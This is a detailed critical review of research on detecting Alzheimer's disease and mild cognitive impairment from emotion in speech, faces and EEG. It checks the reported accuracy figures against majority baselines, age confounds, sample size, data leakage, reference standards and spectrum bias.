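*Acoustic Emotion Analysis for Novel Detection of Alzheimer's Dementia* (Sviderski, Barakat and Allen, 2024) uses a five-step system to detect Alzheimer's disease from emotion in the voice, with no information about the words.

1. It cleans the recording. The team took 1,283 recordings from the Pitt Corpus, an English-language collection of speech by people with and without dementia, and removed the background hiss.
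2. It cuts the recording into overlapping segments a few seconds long.
3. It passes each segment to wav2vec 2.0, a neural network that learns general patterns of speech from unlabelled audio. The team used a version that another developer had trained further to recognise emotion.
4. For each segment, the network outputs a probability for each of eight categories (angry, calm, disgusted, fearful, happy, neutral, sad and surprised).
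5. It summarises each emotion over the whole recording, for instance by its average, maximum and spread. A classifier receives these summaries along with the person's age, sex, education and race.

The best classifier reached 88.9% accuracy and an F1 score of 0.93. Neither figure is as good as it looks.

The emotion scores seem to contain very little information. A network that could not tell the eight emotions apart would give each a probability of 0.125, and in the example recording that Sviderski and colleagues print, nearly every probability lies between 0.11 and 0.14. A network whose final layer had never learned to recognise emotion would produce much the same output. The classifier may still have found a pattern in the small differences, but there is little reason to think that pattern reflects emotion.

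The baseline is also high. One of the other classifiers scored 80.75% accuracy and an F1 of 0.8935 at every segment length. Labeling every recording "Alzheimer's" would give exactly those scores if 80.75% of the recordings came from patients, because precision would be 0.8075 and recall would be 1. The best classifier therefore beat the majority baseline by about 8 percentage points.

Even that gain may come partly from the mix of tasks. The recordings covered four tasks: picture description, recall, making sentences and listing words. *Speech Paralinguistic Approach for Detecting Dementia Using Gated Convolutional Neural Network* (Rodrigues Makiuchi, Warnita and colleagues, 2021) reports 255 recordings from patients and 233 from healthy people for the picture task in the same corpus. If the two teams selected recordings in roughly the same way, the other three tasks contain about 780 recordings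 from patients and only 14 from healthy people. Software that labelled all of those "Alzheimer's" would be right 98% of the time, and would then need to get only about 74% of the picture descriptions right to reach 88.9% overall.

Rodrigues Makiuchi and colleagues reached 73.1% accuracy on the picture descriptions without any emotion labels. Their network used 76 basic measures of the sound, such as pitch, taken every hundredth of a second, and they tested it on speakers who were not in the training data.

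Sviderski and colleagues describe balancing their test groups by diagnosis but do not mention keeping each person's recordings in the same group. Many people in the corpus returned for further visits, and in Rodrigues Makiuchi's selection, 267 people supplied 488 recordings. A classifier given age, sex, education and race can often recognise a person whose recordings it was trained on.

Sviderski and colleagues partly justify their approach by arguing that depression is common in Alzheimer's disease, so software that detects depression should help to detect Alzheimer's. They report that 20% to 30% of patients have depressive symptoms. Even a perfect depression detector would therefore miss at least 70% of patients, and it would also flag every depressed person whose memory is fine.

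### Emotional tone compared with words and pauses

A fair test would train a classifier on words and pauses, then add emotion scores and check whether it performs better on people whose data it was not trained on. Sviderski's team did not run this test, and neither did the other speech studies described below. Researchers have, however, compared words with sound many times.

Software usually detects cognitive impairment more accurately from a speaker's words than from the sound of their speech. *The INESC-ID Multi-Modal System for the ADReSS 2020 Challenge* (Pompili, Rolland and Abad, 2020) describes an entry in a competition to detect Alzheimer's disease in picture descriptions by patients and healthy people of matched age and sex. The best system combined words and sound and reached 81.25% accuracy. Words outperformed sound when the two were tested separately, and merging them early in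 processing brought no improvement. The review *The order in speech disorder* (2025) describes another study in which software reached 74.65% from sound alone and 84.51% from words alone. Those figures would fit a test on 71 people, with 53 and 60 classified correctly, so the apparent advantage of words would rest on about seven people. In another study in the same review, combining words and sound added 5 percentage points, so sound is not always redundant.

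*Linguistic and Audio Embedding-Based Machine Learning for Alzheimer's Dementia* (2025) extends the comparison to MCI. Words were better for classifying people by cognitive status, while the internal output of Whisper, a speech-recognition network, was best for predicting MMSE scores. That output reflects both the sound and the content of speech, but Whisper was not trained to represent emotion.

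Pauses and speaking rate are also quite informative on their own. *The order in speech disorder* reports accuracies of about 70% in two studies that detected Alzheimer's disease across several languages, mainly from such features. Long pauses can be explained cognitively, without reference to emotion, because a person who cannot find a word stops to search for it.

All of these figures except those from the 2025 competition entry concern Alzheimer's disease, and MCI is harder to detect. Rodrigues Makiuchi's team reached 80.8% accuracy when separating dementia from healthy speech in a Japanese database, but 60.6% when the software also had to pick out people with MCI. The two figures are not directly comparable, because guessing is right less often with three groups, but 60.6% is still too low for clinical use.

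In *Screening of Mild Cognitive Impairment Through Conversations With Humanoid Robots* (2023), Yoshii, Kimura and colleagues recorded 47 people with MCI and 47 cognitively normal people during the MMSE and during a chat about their health and meals with Pepper, a humanoid robot. A hidden operator chose the robot's replies. Software measured 17 features of delivery, including response time, silences and jitter, which is tiny irregularity in the pitch of the voice. It classified 66.0% of people correctly from the MMSE conversation and 68.1% from the robot chat, a difference of two people out of 94. Guessing would give 50%.

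The individual features were weaker than the p-values suggest. Sixteen of the 17 differed significantly between the groups during the robot chat, many at p < 0.001, but only one, a jitter measure, reached the threshold for a small effect (r = 0.1). An effect below that threshold cannot produce p < 0.001 with only 94 people, so the analysis must have treated more than a thousand stretches of speech, many from the same person, as independent. The groups also differed in age and sex, which both affect the voice. The people with MCI were on average 3.4 years older, and 20 of them were women, compared with 27 of the healthy group.

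Most of the success of speech screening does not come from emotion. When a vendor cites accuracy figures for speech to support an emotion-based tool, the evidence is usually about vocabulary and pauses.

### Emotion that listeners hear

Jeong and colleagues used eleven human raters instead of software. The raters listened to picture descriptions by 54 people with Alzheimer's disease and 54 healthy people of similar age and sex, and labelled each utterance as neutral or as one of six emotions. They heard emotion in 16.9% of the patients' utterances and 5.7% of the healthy people's. This resembles Jiang's finding of more expressive faces in people with low MoCA scores, and goes against the idea that impairment simply flattens expression.

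The emotion labels were unreliable, though. After training, agreement between raters was between 0.23 and 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The four people who rated the healthy speakers each labelled between 5% and 26% of utterances as emotional, and Jeong's team dropped one of them because that rater's pattern differed from the others. Since raters could differ fivefold on the same recordings, a threefold difference between the two groups is less convincing, particularly as different panels rated them. Five people rated each patient, and a tie between neutral and an emotion was counted as the emotion. Such ties were less likely for the healthy speakers, who had only three raters.

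The raters also couldn't agree on a label for 137 of the patients' utterances and 9 of the healthy people's, most of which sounded flat. The main analysis leaves these out. Counting them all as neutral would reduce the patients' figure from 16.9% to 13.8%, still more than double the healthy people's. The significance test treats utterances as independent, although each speaker contributed about 14, so a few lively patients could account for much of the gap.

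The emotion that raters heard was often a response to the task. Some patients swore in frustration when they ran out of things to describe. Others laughed to cover for a word they could not find. Jeong's team trained its raters to distinguish happy laughter from helpless laughter, which they labelled as sadness, but ordinary emotion-recognition software would probably label both as joy. Emotional speech in these recordings may be partly a side effect of struggling with language. If so, measuring language directly would work better for screening.

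Jeong and colleagues also found that when healthy people sounded sad, their pitch dropped by about 3.5 semitones from its usual level, while the patients' pitch hardly moved. If this holds up, software trained on healthy voices would miss sadness in patients. But the comparison uses only 5 sad utterances from the healthy group and 15 from the patients, and they say it needs replication.

*Analysis of emotional prosody as a tool for differential diagnosis* (Oh, Morris and colleagues, 2023) included people with MCI, who are absent from Jeong's corpus. The pilot study measured 22 features of the voice and tested how listeners perceived its emotional tone. It included nine people with MCI, ten with Alzheimer's-type dementia, five with vascular dementia and ten healthy people. These groups were too small to establish how accurate any feature is, but the results could suggest features for a larger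 study.

Depression is the main rival explanation for any difference in emotional tone. *Validating Computational Markers of Depressive Behavior* (2026) found that arousal in speech matters more than valence for detecting depression, so a screening tool that scores arousal in the voice would be using a marker of depression. Separating depression from dementia may be possible, as Yoshii and colleagues describe a study in which software analysis of clinical interviews found differences between the voices of patients with major depression and patients with dementia. An emotion-based tool has to be shown to separate the two in people with mild impairment.

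### Brain responses to emotional pictures

EEG records small voltage changes on the scalp that arise when many brain cells are active together. It can time the brain's response to within milliseconds, but blinks and jaw movements produce much larger voltages than the brain does.

Researchers use EEG to study emotion in two ways. The older method measures event-related potentials, the brain's average responses to a picture or other event. The response to one picture may be 5 microvolts, amid 20 microvolts of unrelated activity. Averaging 30 responses preserves the 5 microvolts but divides the random background by the square root of 30, to under 4 microvolts. The peaks of the resulting wave are named for their direction and order. N2, a negative peak about 200 to 300 milliseconds after the event, reflects the detection of conflict, and P3, a later positive peak, reflects the effort to hold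 back an action. In the newer method, described below, software classifies brain rhythms recorded while a person watches a film.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of emotional stimulus on response inhibition*, used event-related potentials to study MCI. They recruited 44 people from a day centre and a nursing home in Nanjing and recorded from 64 electrodes, but analysed only a few along the midline of the head. In each trial, participants saw a pleasant, unpleasant or neutral picture for a second, then a 1 or a 2, and pressed the matching key. In a quarter of trials, a red square followed the number, and they had to avoid pressing. The first experiment varied how pleasant the pictures were, and the second also varied how exciting they were. After excluding people whose recordings were too noisy, the team analysed 18 people with MCI and 18 healthy people in the first experiment,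 and 19 with MCI and 18 healthy people in the second.

Unpleasant pictures delayed the N2 response in the first experiment, and exciting ones made it harder to stop in the second. Both effects appeared across the whole sample, so they reveal something about emotion and attention but do not help to identify MCI. A screening test needs a difference between the groups. The study found two:

- In the second experiment the N2 wave was weaker in people with MCI, at 2.1 microvolts compared with −1.9 in the healthy group (a stronger N2 is more negative). This difference was about the same whichever pictures people saw, so emotion had nothing to do with it.
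- Also in the second experiment, P3 came about 10 milliseconds later after unpleasant pictures than after pleasant ones in the MCI group only. This is the one result that ties emotion to MCI.

A difference of 10 milliseconds is small compared with the variation between individuals, whose P3 timings had a standard deviation of around 40 milliseconds. The effect was also missing from the first experiment, where the MCI group's average timings after unpleasant and pleasant pictures were 405.0 and 405.1 milliseconds. Across the two experiments, Wang and colleagues tested 48 effects involving a difference between the groups. Two were significant at the usual 5% threshold, where two or three would be expected by chance.

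The N2 difference is more plausible, because it was in the same direction in the first experiment and earlier work on MCI found something similar. If the measurements are roughly normally distributed, its size corresponds to an AUC of about 0.70. The test requires an electrode cap and at least 20 minutes of pressing keys. According to the abstract, the study verified impaired inhibition in MCI, but the two groups were about equally good at stopping.

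The participants were also unusually young, with a median age in the first experiment of 59 in the MCI group and 55.5 in the healthy group. Wang's team excluded people with depression but did not measure depressive symptoms, which it lists as a limitation. These symptoms matter because depression changes these brain responses. *Dysfunction of Emotion Regulation in Mild Cognitive Impairment Individuals* reports that people with both MCI and depressive symptoms show a larger late positive potential in response to unpleasant pictures. This is a slow wave that begins about 300 milliseconds after a picture appears. According to a meta-analysis that Wang and colleagues cite, 25% of people with MCI in the community and 40% of those in clinics are depressed.

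A larger study found a clearer difference in behaviour. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Electrophysiological Studies of Cognitive Reappraisal Success and Failure in aMCI*, showed unpleasant pictures to 44 people with amnestic MCI and 72 healthy people. Before some of the pictures, participants received a more neutral description meant to help them reinterpret the scene and feel less upset. The descriptions did not help 23 of the people with MCI (52%) and 26 of the healthy people (36%). A chi-square test on those counts gives p = 0.09. Xiao's team linked failure to reinterpret the pictures to altered brain responses, but failure was common in both groups, so it would make a poor screening test. Flagging everyone who failed would give a sensitivity of 52% and a specificity of 64%.

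In a newer study, *Negative emotion recognition impairments despite preserved neural activity*, 30 people with MCI and 30 healthy people looked at emotional faces during functional MRI, which tracks blood flow in the brain. The MCI group was worse at recognising sadness, but direct comparisons across the whole brain showed no significant difference between the groups for any emotion. Functional MRI picks up slower and deeper activity than EEG, so this does not rule out an electrical difference, though it makes a large one less likely.

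### Brain rhythms during films and at rest

Software can also analyse EEG by dividing the signal into rhythms of different frequencies, from delta (under 4 cycles a second) through theta, alpha and beta to gamma (above 30). A classifier then learns which mixture of rhythms goes with a condition. This method does not require averaging responses to separate pictures, so it suits emotional films, which last for minutes and have no single moment to average around.

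The main test in older people with and without cognitive impairment is MECO, in which EEG from two forehead electrodes predicted emotions only slightly better than chance in people whose data was not used for training. Chen and colleagues chose two electrodes to make the equipment easier to wear. More electrodes might improve the predictions, but an older person in a care home is unlikely to accept wearing a 64-electrode cap every day.

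Resting EEG, recorded while the person sits quietly, has much better support, but it does not involve emotion. The review *Emotion expressions and cognitive impairments in the elderly* summarises a study by Meghdadi and colleagues of 26 people with Alzheimer's disease, 53 with MCI and 246 healthy people. Slow rhythms were stronger in both patient groups, while alpha was weaker only in Alzheimer's disease. The ratio of theta to alpha was the measure that differed most between Alzheimer's patients and healthy people. The change was again smaller in MCI.

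Studies like Meghdadi's support devices that record EEG at rest, though a brochure for an emotional EEG headset may cite them because the headset uses the same electrodes. If a device shows emotional films, its developer needs to prove that the films screen better than a few minutes of recording at rest. Tasks without emotional content are also alternatives. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Features of event-related potentials during retrieval of episodic memory*, recorded EEG while people tried to recognise neutral pictures they had seen before. Patients with MCI and biological signs of Alzheimer's disease were slower and less accurate than healthy people, and a clinician could measure both differences without electrodes.

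### Face and voice together

*Emotion expressions and cognitive impairments in the elderly* proposes combining facial analysis, EEG and heart rhythm in one contactless assessment, although EEG still requires sensors on the head. The signals are meant to compensate for one another's weaknesses, but combining them makes it harder to know which part of the tool is responsible for its results.

Chu, Wang and colleagues, in *Automated Video Analysis of Audio-Visual Approaches* (2023), filmed 41 people with MCI and 54 with mild to moderate dementia at a Taiwanese hospital while they answered a short questionnaire on mental status. Neural networks using both the images and the sound separated the two groups with 76.0% accuracy and an AUC of 0.77. Labelling everyone as having dementia would have been 57% accurate. With depression and anxiety excluded, accuracy rose to 88.0% and the AUC to 0.93.

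The study had no healthy group, so it tested whether software can tell mild impairment from more severe impairment, whereas screening requires identifying who is impaired in the first place. Doctors rarely need a camera to distinguish dementia from MCI, because they can largely tell the two apart by how well the patient manages daily life. The networks also analysed people answering cognitive questions, so they could have classified them by hesitation and confusion rather than emotion.

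The jump from 76% to 88% suggests that depression and anxiety make this kind of software less accurate. Suppose, hypothetically, that 35 of the 95 people were depressed or anxious. The software classified 72 of the 95 correctly. If it was right about 88% of the 60 others, or 53 people, it was right about only 19 of the 35, little better than chance. The real numbers may differ, especially if the team retrained the networks after the exclusion. But a clinic cannot exclude the quarter or more of its MCI patients who are depressed, so 76% is the figure to plan with, and it applies only to distinguishing MCI from dementia.

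Chu and colleagues also found that the software's predicted test scores correlated with the real ones in women but not in men. With 95 people, that could be due to chance or to which men took part, but it is still a reason to ask any vendor for separate results by sex.

### Allowing for mood

Wei (2026), in *Cognitive States Prediction based on Multimodal Analysis in Online Meeting*, tried to control for mood. Small groups of older people met online to talk about photographs they had prepared, and rated their own mood on a scale of drawn faces before and after. Wei sorted the sessions by how much the person's mood had changed, then looked within each set for facial action units that differed between people with MCI and healthy people. The classifier used only those action units, because Wei reasoned that a change in mood could not explain the differences.

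Before allowing for mood, voice and words together performed about as well (72.5% accuracy, macro F1 of 0.683) as the full set of facial movements (74.2%, 0.675). Afterwards, a simple classifier improved to 71.0% on the selected movements, but the neural network's best result fell to 71.1%, so the best accuracy did not rise. Allowing for mood is still sensible, because a tool that loses about three points but no longer depends on whether the patient enjoyed the conversation is more useful in practice. Wei tested each network on people it had not seen. The mood scale covers only what people report around the session, so someone who has been depressed for months may show no change.

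### The 2026 wearable study

The largest test of combined signals is *Task-evoked multimodal wearable sensing for community-based cognitive impairment assessment* (2026), which assessed 1,385 people aged 60 or over in China, 540 with normal cognition, 777 with MCI and 68 with dementia. Each wore a headband with two EEG channels, a heart sensor and a small microphone, and did 11 activities on a tablet that filmed their face. The activities took about 20 minutes and included resting with eyes closed, describing a scene, mental arithmetic, drawing and searching for a target. The researchers developed the software on 831 people and tested it on the remaining 554.

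The table shows how well each kind of information separated impaired people (MCI or dementia) from unimpaired ones in the development group.

| Information | AUC |
|---|---|
| Demographic details | 0.653 |
| Scores and times on the activities | 0.767 |
| Video of the face | 0.701 |
| Heart signal | 0.721 |
| Speech | 0.754 |
| EEG | 0.789 |
| All four sensors | 0.879 |
| Everything together | 0.930 |

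In the 554 people held back for testing, the full system had an AUC of 0.905. For MCI alone, the AUC was 0.900, with a sensitivity of 84.0% and a specificity of 81.6%. These are by far the best figures for MCI from any study of this size. The sensors appear to add a good deal to people's activity scores.

Very little of this rests on emotion. The software extracts action units, head movements, gaze and blinking from the video, and pitch, pauses, vocabulary and how much of the scene the person mentioned from the speech. It never labels a face or voice as happy or sad. Only one activity has emotional content. In it, people watch film clips and identify the emotion conveyed, so it tests emotion perception while the sensors record them. On its own, this activity gave an AUC of 0.727, fifth among the 11 activities, behind describing a scene (0.767), searching for a target (0.755), arithmetic (0.741)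 and sorting objects (0.740).

When the researchers added the film clips to those four stronger activities, the AUC rose from 0.853 to 0.878. This is the closest the study comes to measuring what emotional material contributes. The confidence intervals overlap, and the researchers report no run with a different fifth activity, so any extra two and a half minutes of recording might have helped as much. Facial signs of emotion changed less from one activity to the next in people with MCI than in healthy people, which fits the blank faces Yang reported. But this is an average difference between groups, and the face had the lowest AUC of the four sensors. Video alone flagged only 40% of impaired people, although it cleared 92% of the unimpaired.

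To simulate a broken sensor, the researchers replaced one signal at a time with typical values in the 554 people. The AUC fell from 0.905 to 0.868 without video, 0.864 without EEG, 0.858 without speech and 0.878 without the heart signal. The system therefore tolerates the loss of one signal reasonably well. These drops probably overstate how much each signal contributes, because a model trained without one signal could learn to rely more on the others.

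Several features of the design would make the system look better than it would in a clinic. The activities follow the seven areas of thinking that the MoCA tests, and MoCA scores were a main ingredient of the diagnosis, along with the MMSE, reported decline, daily functioning and a blinded review by two neurologists. The system therefore partly repeats the MoCA, so the two should tend to agree. The researchers also excluded borderline cases on which the neurologists could not agree, the patients clinicians most want help with. They excluded people with Parkinson's disease, stroke or depression, and anyone taking drugs that might affect cognition, including antihistamines and diabetes medication.

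The paper describes the 554 people as an external validation group, but they and the development group appear to be a single pool split in two. The development group is exactly 60% of the total, the average ages are 71.5 and 71.4, and the supplement describes one recruitment procedure and one set of devices for everybody. Testing on unseen people is still much better than what most studies in this field do. But it does not show that the software would work with another headband, language or hospital's patients, so a buyer should ask where the 554 came from.

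## How to check a reported accuracy figure

Readers can check many published accuracy figures with a calculator, much as the group sizes in the wearable study cast doubt on its "external" validation. The seven checks below use one study of facial emotion as the example. It is one of the more careful studies in this field, so buyers should expect its remaining problems to be common.

### The Turin study

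For *AI-Based Facial Emotion Analysis for Early and Differential Diagnosis of Dementia*, Letizia Bergamasco and colleagues filmed 64 people at a hospital in Turin: 28 healthy volunteers, 26 people with MCI and 10 with dementia. Over about eight minutes, each person saw 28 pictures for six seconds apiece, with matching sounds. The pictures and sounds came from two standard collections that large groups of people had rated for valence and arousal.

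Two neural networks estimated valence and arousal in each of about 14,000 video frames per person. The team joined the two series into one list of about 28,000 numbers and gave it to a classifier. The classifier that usually did best, k-nearest neighbours, finds the few people in the training data whose numbers are most similar to the new person's and assigns the label that most of them have.

This study's diagnoses of Alzheimer's disease are more reliable than those in most studies of facial emotion. The team recruited patients during visits to a memory clinic, before anyone knew their diagnosis. Specialists then diagnosed them using neuropsychological tests, brain scans and a lumbar puncture to measure amyloid and tau in the fluid around the brain and spinal cord.

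The Turin team also tested carefully, using nested cross-validation. It set aside each of five groups of participants in turn for testing, and chose the settings, such as how many neighbours to consult, by a smaller cross-validation within the other four. This stops researchers from overstating accuracy by trying several settings and reporting the best result.

| Comparison | People | Reported accuracy | Majority baseline |
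|---|---|---|---|
| Any impairment or healthy | 36 and 28 | 73.6% | 56.3% |
| MCI or healthy | 26 and 28 | 76.0% | 51.9% |
| Dementia or healthy | 10 and 28 | 73.6% | 73.7% |
| MCI, dementia or healthy | 26, 10 and 28 | 64.1% | 43.8% |
| Alzheimer's or another cause | 17 and 19 | 75.4% | 52.8% |

### Check 1: the majority baseline

Calling all 38 people in the dementia comparison healthy would be right for 28 of them, or 73.7%. The reported accuracy is 73.6%.

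The small difference disappears when accuracy is averaged over the five test groups. The team kept the ratio of patients to volunteers about the same in each, so three groups must have had 6 healthy people and 2 with dementia, and the other two 5 and 2. Calling everyone healthy scores 6/8, or 75.0%, in the first three groups and 5/7, or 71.4%, in the other two. The average is 73.6% with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, exactly the figures the Turin team reports.

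The reported F1 score also matches what a classifier would get by labelling everyone healthy. Its F1 for dementia would be 0. For healthy people, recall would be 1 and precision 6/8 or 5/7, which gives an F1 of 0.857 or 0.833. Averaging each with 0 gives a macro F1 of 0.429 in three groups and 0.417 in two. The mean across all five groups is 0.424, with a standard deviation of 0.006, exactly as reported. The classifier therefore almost certainly missed all ten people with dementia.

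The researchers noticed the low F1 and attributed it to the small number of dementia patients. But their rule was to pick the model with the highest accuracy, and that model identified none of the patients. Their k-nearest-neighbours model had an accuracy of 73.2% and a macro F1 of 0.487, which is only possible if it identified some of them.

The three-group result probably has the same flaw. An accuracy of 64.1% means the classifier was right about 41 of 64 people. If it never predicted dementia, those 41 would all be healthy or have MCI, and the F1 scores for those two groups would average about 0.69 (twice 41, divided by the 64 predictions plus the 54 people in those groups). The F1 score for dementia would be 0, so the average across all three groups would be about 0.46, close to the reported 0.463.

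The review *Artificial Intelligence, speech and language processing approaches to monitoring Alzheimer's Disease* (2020) found that many studies report plain accuracy for groups of unequal size, which can be misleading. This problem doesn't affect the Turin results for MCI and for Alzheimer's disease against other causes, because their groups were nearly equal in size.

### Check 2: age

The healthy volunteers in Turin had a mean age of 58.8 years (standard deviation 6.9), and the people with MCI had a mean age of 68.2 (standard deviation 9.3). Suppose that ages in both groups are normally distributed, and that someone ignores the videos and calls everyone over 63.5, the midpoint between the two means, impaired.

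1. The cut-off is 4.7 years above the healthy average, or 0.68 standard deviations. About 75% of a normal distribution lies below that point, so the rule clears 21 of the 28 volunteers.
2. It is 4.7 years below the MCI average, or 0.51 standard deviations. About 69% lies above that point, so the rule flags 18 of the 26 patients.
3. Together that is 39 people out of 54, or 72%.

The classifier's 76.0% accuracy means it classified 41 of 54 people correctly, two more than age alone would. The comparison is worse for the classifier in dementia. Those patients had a mean age of 72.9 years with a standard deviation of only 3.8, so an age cut-off of 67 would classify about 34 of the 38 people correctly, or 90%.

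These estimates are based on averages and do not prove that the classifier used age, but it could easily have done so. Emotion software makes more errors on older faces, so its valence scores may shift with age regardless of what the person feels. The patients' average valence was slightly lower than the volunteers'. At Emory, too, age alone predicted impairment better than emotion labels did. Education could also explain the Turin result, since the volunteers had an average of 15.6 years of education, the MCI group 13.7 and the dementia group 10.4.

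Unequal groups are a general weakness of this research. *A systematic literature review of automatic Alzheimer's disease detection* found average reported accuracies of 89% for Alzheimer's disease and 82% for MCI from speech and language, and concluded that researchers could balance their groups better. Researchers can address this problem by testing whether emotion scores improve a model that uses only age, sex and education. The Turin team already has everyone's age and could do this without filming anyone else.

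### Check 3: sample size

With 54 people, an accuracy of 76% is a rough estimate. The standard error of a proportion is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, which here is √(0.76 × 0.24 / 54), or 0.058. The 95% confidence interval is 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, or about 65% to 87%, and the 72% for age is well within it.

The Turin team reports the result as 0.760 ± 0.041, where 0.041 is the standard deviation of the five test groups' scores, not a margin of error. Each group had about 11 people, so one more or one fewer correct classification changes a group's score by about nine percentage points.

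A confidence interval of five percentage points either way would take about 280 people. Sensitivity is measured only on the impaired participants, so a vendor would need a similar number of people with MCI to report it that precisely, plus the unimpaired participants.

Published accuracy figures from small studies are mostly too high, whereas imprecision alone would produce errors in both directions. Berisha, Krantsevich and colleagues (2022), in *Are reported accuracies in the clinical speech machine learning literature overoptimistic?*, examined 77 publications on detecting dementia from speech and found that reported accuracy fell as samples grew. It should have risen, because software that learns from more people should do better.

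*Systematic Misestimation of Machine Learning Performance in Neuroimaging Studies of Depression* (2019) shows how this can happen. The researchers trained software to detect depression in the brain scans of 1,868 people, and it was 61% accurate. Samples of 100 drawn from the same people gave accuracies as high as 75%. A team that happened to get a high accuracy would have an exciting result to publish, while a team that got a low one might not publish. Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2025), in *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*, found that reported accuracy also falls as samples get larger in other sciences that use machine learning. They attribute this to overfitting as well as selective publication.

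A model overfits when it learns quirks of its training data that don't recur in new people. Berisha and Liss (2024), in *Responsible development of clinical speech AI*, warn that this is likely when a model receives many measurements from few patients. The Turin classifier received about 28,000 numbers for each of 54 people. With so many numbers, two people can look similar for reasons unrelated to their memory.

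### Check 4: leakage and recording conditions

Data leakage occurs when software gets information about the test data during training. Most often, the same person appears in both the training and test sets, which can make a useless tool appear perfect.

Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*. They took resting EEG from 49 people with Alzheimer's dementia and 49 people from the same memory clinic who had complaints but no measurable impairment, and cut each recording into two-second pieces. When they shuffled all the pieces before dividing them into training and test sets, a neural network classified 99.8% of the test pieces correctly. When they kept each person's pieces in the same set, the same network classified 53.0% correctly, which was indistinguishable from guessing.

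Of 63 published studies that applied similar networks to EEG, only 17 clearly avoided the mistake. Studies of brain scans have the same problem. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis*, a review of 44 studies, describes one in which accuracy fell from 94% to 66% when the researchers split the scans by person instead of by slice, so that no one's scans were in both the training and test data. The split within viewings that inflated MECO's emotion results is a similar mistake.

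A statement that the researchers "split by subject" is usually enough, but participant identifiers can be unreliable. *Subject-Wise Depression Screening from Eight-Channel Resting-State EEG* describes a dataset that reuses the same participant numbers in its depressed and healthy folders, so software that splits by number alone would treat different people as the same person.

#### Silence in the Pitt Corpus

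Testing a model on people it wasn't trained on does not help if the patients' recordings differ from the healthy people's in ways unrelated to the disease. The clearest known case is the Pitt Corpus, the speech collection Sviderski's team used. *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2024) is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's body language.

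One study used one recording per person, kept only the silences and joined them together, so that the length of individual pauses was lost. A neural network trained on up to 35 seconds of this silence identified Alzheimer's disease with 98.9% accuracy. The study also trained a network on the participants' speech and tested it on the interviewers' voices, labelled with the diagnosis of whoever was being interviewed. Its predictions matched these labels 83.1% of the time, although no interviewer had the disease.

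The same method was 57.3% accurate on the silences in a set of Mandarin recordings, which is close to guessing. After Liu's team removed steady background noise from the Pitt recordings and evened out the volume, accuracy fell to 63.1% on the silences and from 97.2% to 82% on the full recordings. The team concluded that the network had learned the background noise and other features of the recording environment. Sviderski's team sensibly removed the hiss from its recordings.

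Other collections may have similar flaws. Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise*, tested five collections covering depression, Parkinson's disease, stuttering and speech disorders caused by weak muscle control. Models often scored as well on silence as on full recordings, and from silence alone they could tell where people who stutter had been recorded (F1 of 0.89). In one Parkinson's collection, however, one type of model scored 0.74 on full recordings and 0.46 on silence.

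Cleaning the audio afterwards doesn't fully solve the problem. Sun, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaner Speech, Weaker Generalization*, found that models trained on the uncleaned Pitt recordings did best on 56 recordings made elsewhere, with a macro F1 of 0.74. Those models must have learned real features of speech along with the noise, and cleaning seems to have distorted some of those features.

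Lighting can cause a similar problem in studies of faces. *Automatic Detection of Cognitive Impairment Through Facial Emotion Analysis* (Bergamasco, Lorenzo and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the Turin group, describes a Japanese study that filmed dementia patients under different conditions from healthy people. Software was 79% accurate using image features that are sensitive to light, 71% using facial muscle movements and 66% using the geometry of the face. Differences in lighting may account for some of the 79% figure.

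The Turin study does well on this check. The team put each participant's data in either the training set or the test set, never both, and filmed everyone in one room with one type of webcam. The study does not report whether patients and volunteers were filmed in the same months, which would be worth asking.

### Check 5: the reference standard

If researchers label people by their MMSE or MoCA score, the software learns to predict the result of a paper test, which a clinic could give directly in around ten minutes.

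Errors in the label also add to errors in the tool. Suppose a paper test flags 80% of impaired people and clears 80% of the others, and software agrees with the test 90% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, the software flags an impaired person either when it matches a correct label (0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72) or when it differs from an incorrect one (0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02). Its real sensitivity is therefore 74%, as is its specificity by the same calculation, although the vendor would report 90% accuracy.

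Better training labels can help more than a better network. For *Improved automatic speech-based cognitive assessment using neuropsychologically calibrated diagnostic labels*, Pahar, Illingworth and colleagues (2026) trained software on online conversations with 720 people, nearly all of whom had supplied their own diagnosis. They then replaced these labels with ones based on memory tests and, where available, MoCA scores, counting 17 or below as dementia, 18 to 25 as MCI and anything higher as healthy. They tested both versions on 150 people whom clinics had diagnosed. On one of the conversation's questions, the new labels raised F1 from 0.70 to 0.83. Training on labels that fell short of a clinical diagnosis did not undermine these scores, because the team used only clinical diagnoses for the test.

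Clinical diagnoses can also be wrong, which is why the Turin team's lumbar punctures are valuable. *A Tutorial on Clinical Speech AI Development* (Ng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) cites meta-analyses in which doctors' diagnoses of Alzheimer's disease had a sensitivity of 71% to 87% and a specificity of 44% to 71%.

The lumbar punctures establish the cause of the impairment, but the headline result is about whether impairment is present. The Turin study separated MCI from dementia using the MMSE (20 or above for MCI) and two questionnaires about daily activities. Some patients had only subjective complaints, and the published criteria set no upper MMSE limit for the MCI group, so a few people in it may have had no measurable impairment.

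The volunteers had no lumbar puncture. To be included, they needed an MMSE of at least 26 and full marks for daily activities, and they averaged 25.4 on the MoCA. If their MoCA scores are roughly normally distributed, about half scored 25 or less, which Pahar's team would have labelled MCI. Labelling impaired people as healthy usually blurs the difference between groups, so it may have made the Turin classifier look less accurate than it is. The 76.0% measures how well the software separates memory-clinic patients from volunteers who did well on the MMSE.

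### Check 6: the spectrum of patients

A test looks more accurate when researchers compare people who are clearly ill with people who are clearly well, because this leaves out the people in between, whom the test is meant for. This is called spectrum bias.

The Turin patients are a realistic group for a memory clinic because the team recruited them as they arrived. The volunteers are not a realistic group, because they were younger and better educated than the patients and the team excluded anyone with a neurological or psychiatric disorder. The team did not exclude patients for depression alone. If some patients were depressed and no volunteer was, software that detected low mood would have scored well.

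Chu's software did better once the researchers left out people with depression and anxiety. *Speech Quality Feature Analysis for Classification of Depression and Dementia Patients* made the harder comparison, between patients with depression and patients with dementia. It notes that most of the studies it compares itself with had tested healthy people against people with symptoms.

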